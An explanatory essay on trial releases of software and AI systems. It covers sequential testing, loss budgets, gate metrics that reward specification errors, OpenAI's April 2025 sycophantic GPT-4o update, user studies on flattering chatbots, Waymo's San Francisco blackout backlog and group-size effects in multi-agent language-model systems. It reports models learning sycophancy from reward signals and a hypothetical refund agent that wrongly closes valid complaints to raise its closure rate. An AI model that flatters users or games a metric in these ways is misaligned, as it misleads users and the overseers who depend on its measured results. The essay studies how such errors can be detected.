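Approving a version takes far more data than rejecting a bad one. The developer sets a tolerance and approves the version once the confidence bands show that any difference is smaller. By the formula of Lindon and colleagues, even a single-use test needs about 350,000 observations in each group to show with 95% confidence that no share differs by more than one percentage point. The refund error changes outcomes by only a twentieth of a point. Such a test can stop a badly broken agent within minutes, but the company still needs people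 to read individual cases to find the rare wrongful closures.

### Sizing each stage from a loss budget

A company can also start from the loss it is willing to accept. The loss-budget algorithm of Li and colleagues sets the size of each stage so that the probability of the total loss exceeding the budget B is at most the tolerance δ.

The algorithm divides this tolerance between the stages. If the rollout has a chance Δ of breaking the budget at each stage, given that it has not done so before, it gets through all T stages with probability (1 − Δ)^T. Setting this equal to 1 − δ gives

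Δ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T).

With δ = 0.05 and five stages, Δ is about 1% per stage. The company can also divide the tolerance unequally, or reserve some of it for later stages if it expects to improve the product during the rollout.

To find the size of a stage, the algorithm starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the company believes about the average outcome under each version. After each stage, it uses the results to update the prior into a posterior. It uses the posterior to predict the total loss if m more users receive the new version. Random differences between users add variance proportional to m to this prediction, while uncertainty about the true average effect adds variance proportional to m², because any error in estimating that average applies to every user. The algorithm solves a quadratic equation for the largest m that keeps the predicted risk of exceeding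 the budget within Δ.

Suppose the refund company accepts a 1% chance of losing more than $2,000. Before the launch, it expects the agent to make no difference on average, with a standard deviation of $1 per complaint. If this uncertainty is normally distributed, there is about a 1% chance that the agent will lose more than $2.32 per complaint. The first stage can therefore include about 860 complaints, since 860 × $2.32 is close to $2,000. This calculation ignores random differences between complaints. If the results show no loss and reduce the standard deviation to 10 cents, the next stage can be about ten times as large.

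Li and colleagues simulated rollouts of ten stages with 500 users each. Larger budgets and tolerances generally led to faster expansion. When a version began as harmful and improved over time, a small budget could prevent it from reaching half the users, and saving budget for later stages sped up the release. They also ran 5,000 simulations for each of several types of outcome, with a tolerance of 5%. For four types, including one with heavy tails, the rollout broke its budget only about 1.2% of the time. The paper describes the average effect as the same across these four, but the settings as printed make the new version worse than the old one in two of them and better in the other two, where the rollout could hardly break its budget.

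In a fifth simulation, the new version became worse at every stage, and the algorithm failed to control the risk, as its designers expected. The algorithm predicts each stage from the earlier ones, so it keeps underestimating a growing harm. Li and colleagues also compared its schedules with a six-stage release at LinkedIn, using simulated individual data because the real data was private. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen their schedule without a formal budget, but it was roughly consistent with one of the algorithm's.

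None of the simulated outcomes resembled the refund error, in which nearly every case goes well and a few cause a loss of $40. There is a 65% chance that the first 860 complaints include no wrongful closures. If the control group also shows no losses and the company estimates the variation from these results, its estimate will be zero, and the algorithm will expand the release to half of all complaints. The agent would then wrongly close 250 complaints a day, at a cost of $10,000, or five times the budget. The rule of three gives a better warning, since 860 cases without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 1 in 287. A company that uses the algorithm for rare harms should start from a prior that gives those harms meaningful probability, and should not let one stage without errors override it.

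The guarantee also assumes that the company measures the harm and that one user's version doesn't affect another user's outcome.

### Language models and agents

A program can count crashes or time the start of a film, but judging whether a language model has answered a complaint fairly is harder to automate, so companies often have a second model score the answers. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) proposes this for business documents. The new version, called the canary, takes perhaps 10% of live traffic while automated scoring runs continuously on both versions. If the canary's metrics hold or improve over a monitoring window, it takes over all the traffic, and if they get worse, the system automatically returns to the old version. The paper proposes testing on live traffic because a change can do well on a curated test set and still fail on unusual real documents.

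Taken literally, that rule would often reject good versions. If a new version is exactly as good as the old one, random variation will make it look worse about half the time. The company must therefore allow a margin, and the margin determines which errors it can detect. An automated scorer that wrongly flags 1% of good answers creates the same noise as customers who write back without reason. Among 10,000 answers, that means about 100 false flags alongside at most five real errors.

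Comparing answers directly can help people recognise real errors. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes a canary for any change to a model or the infrastructure that runs it, including new weights and new hardware. The system keeps records so that engineers can rerun any flagged request on a reference version. As in shadow testing, a reviewer can then see where the two versions disagree, but not an error they share.

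The correct answer may also arrive late. In their canary for retrained prediction models, Sadeghian and colleagues therefore compare accuracy only on cases whose true outcome is known. Checks on the incoming data run without delay because they need no outcomes. If refund customers have two weeks to write back, a one-day canary ends with no fully settled cases, so its effective sample size is zero.

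Researchers have also applied sequential methods to AI agents. *E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential hypothesis testing to agent verifiers, the programs that judge whether an agent's work is correct. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) addresses the risk of approving a harmful update, which grows with the number of updates. If a test has a 5% chance of approving any given harmful update, a company that tests 20 of them independently has a 64% chance of approving at least one. In the paper's experiments, an AI analyst is revised by another language model, which proposes an update in each of ten rounds. After each decision, the revising model is told whether the update went into use and which estimate or bound determined the decision.

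One way to control the accumulated risk is to divide a single error budget among successive updates, much as Li and colleagues divide theirs among the stages of one release. Another is to test a fixed menu of configurations before the first update, using simulated data with no real effect. The tests run in a set order and stop at the first configuration that fails, and updates can only use configurations from the menu. This keeps the total risk of approving a bad configuration within the chosen limit, however many updates follow. But the analyst can't adopt a new kind of decision rule, and the guarantee covers only the kind of error that the simulated data can reveal.

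## Why can a trial release approve a specification error?

A trial release reveals an error only if the error makes the measured results worse. A specification error often improves them, because the system gets better at whatever its specification rewards, and companies tend to measure much the same thing when deciding whether to expand a release.

Suppose the refund company's staff close 80% of complaints within a day. The agent does the same, except that for 1 in every 2,000 complaints it also closes a valid complaint that staff would have kept open until they paid the refund. Its closure rate is therefore 80.05%. If the company expands the release whenever the agent's closure rate is higher than the control group's, every wrongful closure counts in the agent's favour.

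### A gate metric that rewards the error

Let V be the value of a version, judged by what the company really wants. The training objective is

R = V + E,

where the error term E is whatever the objective rewards beyond that value. The gate metric is

M = V + cE,

where c measures how far the metric shares the error. If c = 0, the metric ignores the error, and if c = 1, it repeats the error in full. When the company compares a new version with the old one, it sees

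ΔM = ΔV + cΔE.

Suppose the new version loses one point of value and gains three points on the error term. If c = 1, the metric rises by two points and the company expands the release, but if c = 0, the metric falls by one point and the company stops. In general, a harmful version passes the gate whenever cΔE is larger than the loss of value.

The measured difference also contains random noise, which shrinks as the canary grows. If the control group is the same size as the canary, the refund agent's chance of approval is as follows.

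| Complaints in each group | Chance that the agent's closure rate is higher |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53% |
| 1,000,000 | 81% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.7% |

A larger sample normally protects a company from being misled by chance. Here, chance is the only thing that could have stopped the release.

Many companies build several versions and release whichever scores best in a trial. Choosing the highest M tends to raise E, but it can raise V as well. If V and E are unrelated across the candidates, the winner is better than average on both, so a flawed metric can still be useful. With c = 1 and normally distributed scores, choosing by M lowers the expected value only if

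Cov(V, E) < −Var(V).

On average, each point of value that a candidate lacks must come with more than one extra point on the error term. This can happen when the easiest way to score well is to do the job badly, such as when an agent closes difficult complaints without reading them.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove related results about how language models learn to flatter. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when they are wrong. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards answers that score well on a reward, which the developer estimates from people's choices between pairs of answers. If g is 1 for a sycophantic answer and 0 for any other, light training changes the frequency of sycophancy by about

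β · Cov(g, r),

where r is the reward, β is the strength of the training, and the covariance is over the answers the model gave beforehand. Sycophancy therefore increases if sycophantic answers earn a higher average reward than the rest. The effect is close to zero if the model almost never gave such answers before training.

They also analyse a system that generates N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. The frequency of sycophancy then changes by exactly

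N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of answers whose reward is no higher than that of the answer in question. As N grows, the very highest-scoring answers matter more, so sycophancy increases if it is overrepresented among them. The selection doesn't create the bias, which is already in the reward. The theorem is about answers, but a company that runs a trial of several model versions and keeps the most popular is making the same kind of selection.

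### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the most detailed account of the decision.

OpenAI had already updated the model several times since its launch in May 2024. For each update, it tested many small changes separately and then combined them. The last stage of training used several reward signals, such as whether answers were correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the use of newer data and the memory feature, which lets the model draw on a user's earlier conversations.

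Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It also noted that memory sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

In review, the update then generally did well on offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The ratings that had helped train the model were therefore also used in approving it.

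Some of the expert staff who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but its launch process had no evaluation for it. Its safety tests mostly dealt with malicious users. The company decided to rely on the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI watched early use and feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, said that 500 million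 people were using ChatGPT each week.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and tested these on users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a channel to discuss that problem.

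After the release, the most vocal users complained publicly. One of them asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The trial had also included real users, but its summary figures did not show the problem these people complained about.

The rollback restored a version from late March called GG, which was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had this fault. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A canary compares the new version with the old one, so it can't reveal an error that both share. If the old version is already too flattering, even a perfect metric will measure only the flattery that the new one adds.

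### Do people rate flattering answers higher?

The GPT-4o case is one company's account of its own failure, and the company made several changes at once. Controlled experiments give better evidence that users rate flattering answers more highly.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants read about a dispute and imagined being its narrator, whom readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. Each participant saw a reply that either endorsed the narrator's behaviour or sided with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or critical.

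Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic answers 9–15% higher, and in the live chats they were 13% more willing to return to the chatbot. Yet the sycophantic answers made people 25–62% more convinced they were in the right and 10–28% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received sycophantic answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

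A company that used these quality ratings as its gate metric would have approved the sycophantic version. In the live chats, 800 users were enough to show a clear lead for that version, of 0.46 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66). However, the experiments had no neutral version, so they compared endorsement only with disapproval. They also measured whether people intended to return, not whether they did.

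Another experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), did include a neutral option. Its 500 participants talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, then chose which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third under an even split. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

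Users' preference for agreeable models has limits. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. After discussing policy questions with the model, 200 people rated the objective version lower than the ordinary one, by 0.78 points for respect and 0.64 for satisfaction on five-point scales. But neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the ordinary one, probably because the ordinary model was already agreeable. It took the user's side 72–80% of the time on questions where a neutral model would do so half the time.

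If a company's current model already flatters people, a satisfaction gate will tend to reject a correction, though it may not favour more flattery. OpenAI came under similar pressure after it released GPT-5, a less validating model, in August 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily use 5% by the end of the year.

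Part of the preference may be for tone rather than agreement, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the two. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) tested tone alone by rewriting comments to sound more receptive without changing their judgement. This raised quality ratings by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale for comments by people, and by less for comments by models. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human choices between AI answers and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

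User ratings contain information about value as well as the error. Discarding them would be a mistake, but the company needs at least one other metric that gets worse when the error grows.

### Finding a metric that the error makes worse

A new metric can have the same specification error as the old one, even if it uses different data. After the rollback, OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction because it had relied too much on short-term feedback. That may help if people eventually tire of flattery, but users of HH came back more often, and participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues expected to do the same. A company that replaces thumbs-up ratings with return visits may therefore approve the same model.

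One way to check a metric is to apply it to a version with a known error. If the metric doesn't get worse, it can't detect that error. Naveed and Fain's strongly sycophantic version provides such a check, although they did not design their study for this purpose.

| Metric | Ordinary model | Strongly sycophantic version | Reveals the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on neutral knowledge questions | 54.3% | 53.6% | no |
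| Accuracy after a user repeatedly defends a wrong answer | 59.6% | 8.7% | yes |
| Supports both sides when each describes the same conflict | 24.6% | 62.7% | yes |
| Gives warmer feedback after the user claims to like the work | 94.7% | 90.4% | no |
| User satisfaction | no significant difference | no significant difference | no |

The first row shows how a sycophantic model can pass an ordinary offline evaluation. The fourth row is more surprising because the test is meant to detect sycophancy, but the ordinary model already did so badly that the sycophantic one had little room to do worse. A model instructed to be sycophantic may also differ from one that became sycophantic in training.

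The refund company could test its metrics on an imaginary agent that closes every complaint immediately and pays nothing. This agent would have a closure rate of 100%, so closure rate fails the test. A better metric would be the share of past complaints refunded by staff that the agent would also have refunded. The imaginary agent would score zero on that metric.

According to Fortune (2025), experts thought at the time of the rollback that small fixes might help but a full solution would require larger changes to how companies develop and train models. OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy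 was less common by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI does not state whether the grader used in training also produced the test results. If it did, the model may partly have learned what that grader counts as sycophancy, and the test results are not an independent measure.

Outside evidence is mixed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the children's media organisation Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns over long conversations. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) tested a later model, GPT-5.4, and found excessive praise in 53.9% of its answers to moral questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9% of such answers, but in only 1.3% of answers about economics and 0.3% about chemistry. Most of this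 praise was for the user's conclusions rather than the user, which makes it harder to detect with a general measure of positive language. These figures don't contradict OpenAI's results, because the definitions and models differ, but they suggest that evaluation results can improve sharply while a related form of the same fault remains common.

### Testers, volunteers and case readers

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025), an independent programmer, argues that OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a qualitative impression and the A/B test looks good.

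Testers also object to good versions, so the company has to decide how much an objection should count. Suppose an objection is right with probability q, a harmful launch would cost H, and delaying a good version would cost D. Waiting is better on average if

qH > (1 − q)D.

If the delay does a tenth as much harm as the harmful launch, the company should wait whenever q is above about 9%. A vague feeling that something is off may well be enough to reach that threshold. The company can use the delay to make the objection testable. At OpenAI, staff could have collected conversations in which users proposed bad ideas and counted how often each version praised the ideas.

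OpenAI also planned, for some updates, an opt-in "alpha" phase in which interested users would give direct feedback before launch. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, which a thumbs-up count cannot capture. But people who volunteer to try a chatbot early may be unusually fond of it. They may also fail to recognise flattery. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "honest". A reader with no stake in the conversation would probably judge better whether the praise was deserved.

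Such readers can check sampled cases directly against what was intended. At the refund company, they would ask whether each customer received the money they were owed, and ignore whether the complaint was marked closed. A random sample will contain few rare errors, so they should first read the cases that made the metric rise. In the example at the start of this section, wrongful closures account for the entire improvement in the closure rate. For a chatbot, reviewers could read conversations in which the new version got a thumbs-up and the old one did not.

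For an October 2025 update to GPT-5, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve the model's answers to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that answers falling short of the desired behaviour became 65–80% less common. The company also added test sets, including one on emotional reliance. This work was a direct attempt to measure what the specification's writers wanted, although OpenAI both defined the desired behaviour and reported the result.

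### Does an independent metric only move the problem?

A sceptic could object that every new metric is another specification that can also be wrong. A company that penalises agreement may get a model that contradicts people who are right, and if the refund company rewards refunds, its agent may pay dishonest customers. A third metric added to check the second would have the same problem.

The best reply is that a second metric can help even if it is also wrong, as long as its errors differ from the first metric's. Suppose the second metric is V + F, where F is its own error term, and the company expands a release only if neither metric falls. A version that loses a point of value must then gain at least a point on both E and F to pass. Training pushes E up because the objective rewards it, but nothing pushes F up unless the two errors are related. If 90% of harmful versions pass the first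 metric and 20% pass the second, and the two results are independent, only 18% pass both.

This reply holds only if the errors are unrelated. They may coincide if the same people write both metrics, or if one language model trains the system and another with similar biases grades it. Naveed and Fain used GPT-4o to judge several of their sycophancy tests, and they acknowledge that automated judgements may miss subjective aspects of the problem.

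Repeated use also weakens a metric's independence. If developers train on F, it becomes part of the objective. Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward with a penalty on agreement, the smallest change that stops training from increasing sycophancy. This is a reasonable way to improve the model, but the measure of agreement can then no longer serve as an independent check. Even a metric used only at the gate loses some of its value if the company keeps submitting new candidates, because the risk of approving a harmful one accumulates, as it does with successive updates.

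The sceptic is right that adding metrics cannot end the regress. People can end it in practice by judging individual cases, because they often recognise a bad outcome that they failed to rule out in advance. In the experiments where participants misjudged formal specifications, they had to foresee everything a rule would allow. A reviewer of a closed complaint has the easier task of deciding whether one customer was treated fairly. Reviewers can still disagree or share a prejudice, so the company should record their reasons and investigate when their verdict conflicts with the metrics. It should also reserve some cases and tests for the final launch decision, keeping them out of training and earlier choices between candidates.

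## Which errors appear only at full scale or after a delay?

A gate metric can only detect failures that happen during the trial. Even if the refund company replaced its closure rate with a sound measure, the share of customers who received the money they were owed, a small release could still pass with an error in it. The failure may depend on a condition that didn't arise, take longer to appear than the company waited, or occur only when many copies act at once.

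### Conditions too rare to occur in a trial

The rule of three assumes independent cases, so a company can look for a rare error by handling more of them. That doesn't work when one event affects every case at the same time. Suppose the refund agent misjudges late parcels whenever the main delivery company is on strike, which happens about once a year. If λ is the average number of strikes per day, a trial of W days contains no strike with probability

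e^(−λW).

A 30-day trial therefore has a 92% chance of missing a strike, whether it covers 300 complaints or 300,000. It would have to last 3/λ days, or three years, to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Running the trial in more places helps if their strikes are independent. Running it for 30 days in each of ten countries then counts as 300 days, which lowers the chance of missing a strike to 44%. If it ran in ten cities that depend on the same delivery company, it would still count as only 30 days.

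### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo first explained what happened in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. A car may also send staff a request to confirm that it can proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. That Saturday its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

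Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that it detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon, and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Cars stay in place until someone replies, so some waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

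Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the backlog.

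*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo said at a hearing in March that the surge in requests had also delayed its hotline.

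The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wrote most of *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an independent analysis, before Waymo had explained what happened. He thought the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received. He also suspected that Waymo had no good way to sort and assign requests when there were more than its staff could answer, which can make delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would. Waymo's account of a backlog fits this last explanation best. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff then have to free the cars in the right order, which may be difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

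Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Going by Waymo's account, it was also a specification error, because the cars were required to ask and wait no matter how many others were already waiting. Stopping is usually cautious for one car, but *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes many incidents in which first responders had to contact the company's remote staff or disable the self-driving system themselves.

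Waymo responded with a fleet-wide update that gives cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. By the end of January it had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a blacked-out region so that cars there send fewer requests. Sending fewer requests should shorten the queue, but it also removes some checks that Waymo originally considered prudent, so the company needs to test whether cars now proceed when they should wait.

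### Why ten cars would have passed

Such a backlog depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose staff can answer 600 requests an hour, and in a blackout each moving car sends five an hour. Ten cars send 50, and nobody waits long. A thousand cars send 5,000, so the backlog initially grows by 4,400 an hour. A ten-car trial in the same blackout, with the same staff and software, would not have revealed the problem.

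The backlog can't keep growing at that rate, because a waiting car sends no further requests. If m cars are moving, they send 5m requests an hour, and the queue stops growing when this equals the 600 that staff can answer:

5m = 600, so m = 120.

The other 880 cars are standing still. Each car drives for an average of 12 minutes and then waits 88 minutes for an answer. It takes about half an hour for 800 cars to stop. The table leaves out random variation and the short time staff need for each answer.

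| Cars in the blackout | Requests per hour at first | Initial growth of the backlog | Cars standing once it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | none | 0 |
| 100 | 500 | none | 0 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 400 an hour | 80 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 4,400 an hour | 880 |

Above 120 cars, every additional car ends up in the queue, so a fleet of 1,000 has no more cars moving than a fleet of 120. Ten cars do no harm here, but the harm product assumes a constant error rate and would therefore predict that 1,000 cars do 100 times as much harm as ten.

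The real threshold for Waymo is unknown because there is no figure for how often its cars ask for help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Seven companies, including Waymo, answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often their assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

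### Groups of language-model agents

Waymo's cars affected one another because they shared staff and streets. When AI agents respond directly to one another, their behaviour can change depending on how many there are, even if nothing runs short.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same language model play a naming game. Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers at most its last five encounters. The agents aren't instructed to agree as a whole group, but in most cases they eventually settle on one word.

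Groups of agents did not always choose what a single agent preferred. A single agent based on Meta's Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more preferred "gay". When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the group grew.

In a small group, a few early matches can by chance spread either word to nearly everyone. In a large group, such accidents mostly cancel out, and a slight tendency in how agents react to recent encounters decides which word spreads. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A trial with a few dozen agents could therefore produce mixed results even if a full deployment would produce the same one every time.

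In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested behaviour that affects a shared resource. Three language models, instructed to be either cooperative or selfish, wrote strategies as short programs. In one game, the players draw on a stock that regrows, like a forest. The stock recovers fully if everyone takes a restrained share each round, but nothing is left if everyone takes the larger share in the first round.

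Groups of four using strategies from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did well whatever the mix of instructions. But groups of 64 scored only 50% on a scale from the worst possible total to the best, even when every strategy came from a cooperative instruction. The other two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, did well in large cooperative groups, so a developer could not have inferred one model's behaviour from another's.

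Willis and colleagues then simulated users who copy the model and instruction of people whose agents earn more. In the forest-like game, the final score was 91% for groups of four and 15% for groups of 64. Scores also fell from 65% to 4% in a game about contributing to a common fund, and from 57% to 23% in one about preventing a shared disaster. A likely reason is that a small group sometimes consists entirely of cooperative agents by chance, and they do so well that other users copy them. A group of 64 is almost never made up entirely of cooperative agents.

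These experiments are good evidence that a test with a few agents can give the wrong answer for many agents, but they don't show much about how often this happens in real products. The games offer only two choices, the agents in the second study can't communicate, and the users in that study care only about payoffs. Willis and colleagues present their results as indications of risk rather than precise predictions. *WolfSociety* (2026) adds that neither study measures how many harmful agents it takes to make a society of a given size fail, and investigates this question in a simulated financial setting.

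### Harm that takes longer than the waiting period

If harm appears D days after the case that caused it, a company that waits W days can see only the harm caused in the first W − D days. If W is shorter than D, it sees none, no matter how many people use the new version.

Suppose the refund company's wronged customers each write back exactly two weeks after the agent closes their complaints. On the seven-day schedule that Apple offers app developers, the agent would be handling all complaints by day 7. It would have made 4,440 wrongful closures by the end of day 14, before the first customer wrote back. A 1% release takes only 14 hours to handle the 6,000 complaints needed to detect this error, but the company must then wait two weeks to learn the outcomes before increasing the agent's share of complaints.

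Delays usually vary, which makes early results look better than they are. A 1% release makes 35 wrongful closures in its first week. If customers are equally likely to write back at any time in the four weeks after a closure, the company receives only about four complaints by the end of that first week, because the average closure is then three and a half days old and only an eighth of the customers have written. The company could conclude that the error rate is an eighth of its true value.

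Some harm builds up through repeated use. One flattering answer may do little damage, but months of them could change how a person handles disagreements. A trial can detect such an effect only if the same people keep the new version throughout. If the company reassigns users every day, each gets only a few days of exposure, so the waiting period is effectively that short too.

In the San Francisco blackout, about five hours passed between the first dark signals and the surge in requests, so an inspection at 4 p.m. would probably have found Waymo's cars crossing dark intersections normally. The rule did not necessarily cause this delay, since the blackout and evening traffic may have grown in the meantime. The harm also continued after Waymo suspended its service. According to SFMTA, reports to the city were most frequent between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, so a gate based only on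 the hours of service would have missed the peak in reports.

### Simulations, load tests, drills and longer stages

Companies have several ways to look for errors that can't appear in a small release. A simulation can test how a thousand cars respond to a blackout without blocking real streets. Flint and colleagues used a simulation to study groups of agents far too large to run directly. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each word in each of the 1,365 possible states of an agent's memory, then had simulated agents choose words using those probabilities. The results closely matched those of games played by the models themselves. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) describes other recent work that predicts a population's behaviour from that of one agent. It also explains that the network between agents can be decisive, because it determines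 what information each agent receives. A company may not know how the agents are connected when its customers' agents deal with agents from other companies.

A simulation also leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of. The queue example needs only three numbers and a multiplication, but someone has to think to ask what happens when every car requests help in the same hour.

In a load test, engineers send artificial requests to a system at the volume they expect from full deployment. This would show whether the robotaxi staff in the example can answer 600 an hour, but not how many requests a blackout causes or how the waiting cars affect traffic. A small trial can get closer to full-scale conditions if the company also shrinks the shared resource. Ten cars with 1% of the staff's time could get six answers an hour to their 50 requests, and most of the cars would soon be stopped. Even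 this wouldn't show cars trapping one another, because that takes many cars on the same streets.

Deliberate tests of rare conditions can measure how many requests each car sends, the other number needed to calculate the critical fleet size. Koopman suggested to Axios that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test facilities and invite city officials. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, with tabletop exercises and, on request, exercises on the road. Waymo told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the regulator's current rulemaking to address. A drill with ten cars and dark traffic signals would look like a success, but it would show that each car sends five requests an hour. Dividing the 600 answers from the load test by those five requests gives a critical fleet size of 120 cars.

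Drills test only the conditions that someone thought to include. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case" because California often loses power, so drills should have included it. Some combinations of conditions are harder to foresee. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that holiday gridlock in July 2026 drained the batteries of idling Waymos, which then blocked traffic for hours.

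Long intermediate stages can reveal conditions that nobody listed. They are also the most direct test for delayed harm, because real people use the system for long enough for the harm to appear. They are less useful for an event that happens once a year, and a stage that is too small won't reveal a problem of scale however long it lasts. In the example, a fleet of 100 cars could go through any number of identical blackouts without a lasting backlog. The company would foresee the problem only if it measured the load on its staff, which would be at 83% of capacity, and calculated the load for the next stage before adding cars.

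Koopman and Cummings both favour extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). The queue example supports this, since a good record with 100 cars is weak evidence of how 1,000 would perform. The right threshold depends on staff and request rates as well as the number of cars, so a regulator would need the figures that companies have so far withheld.

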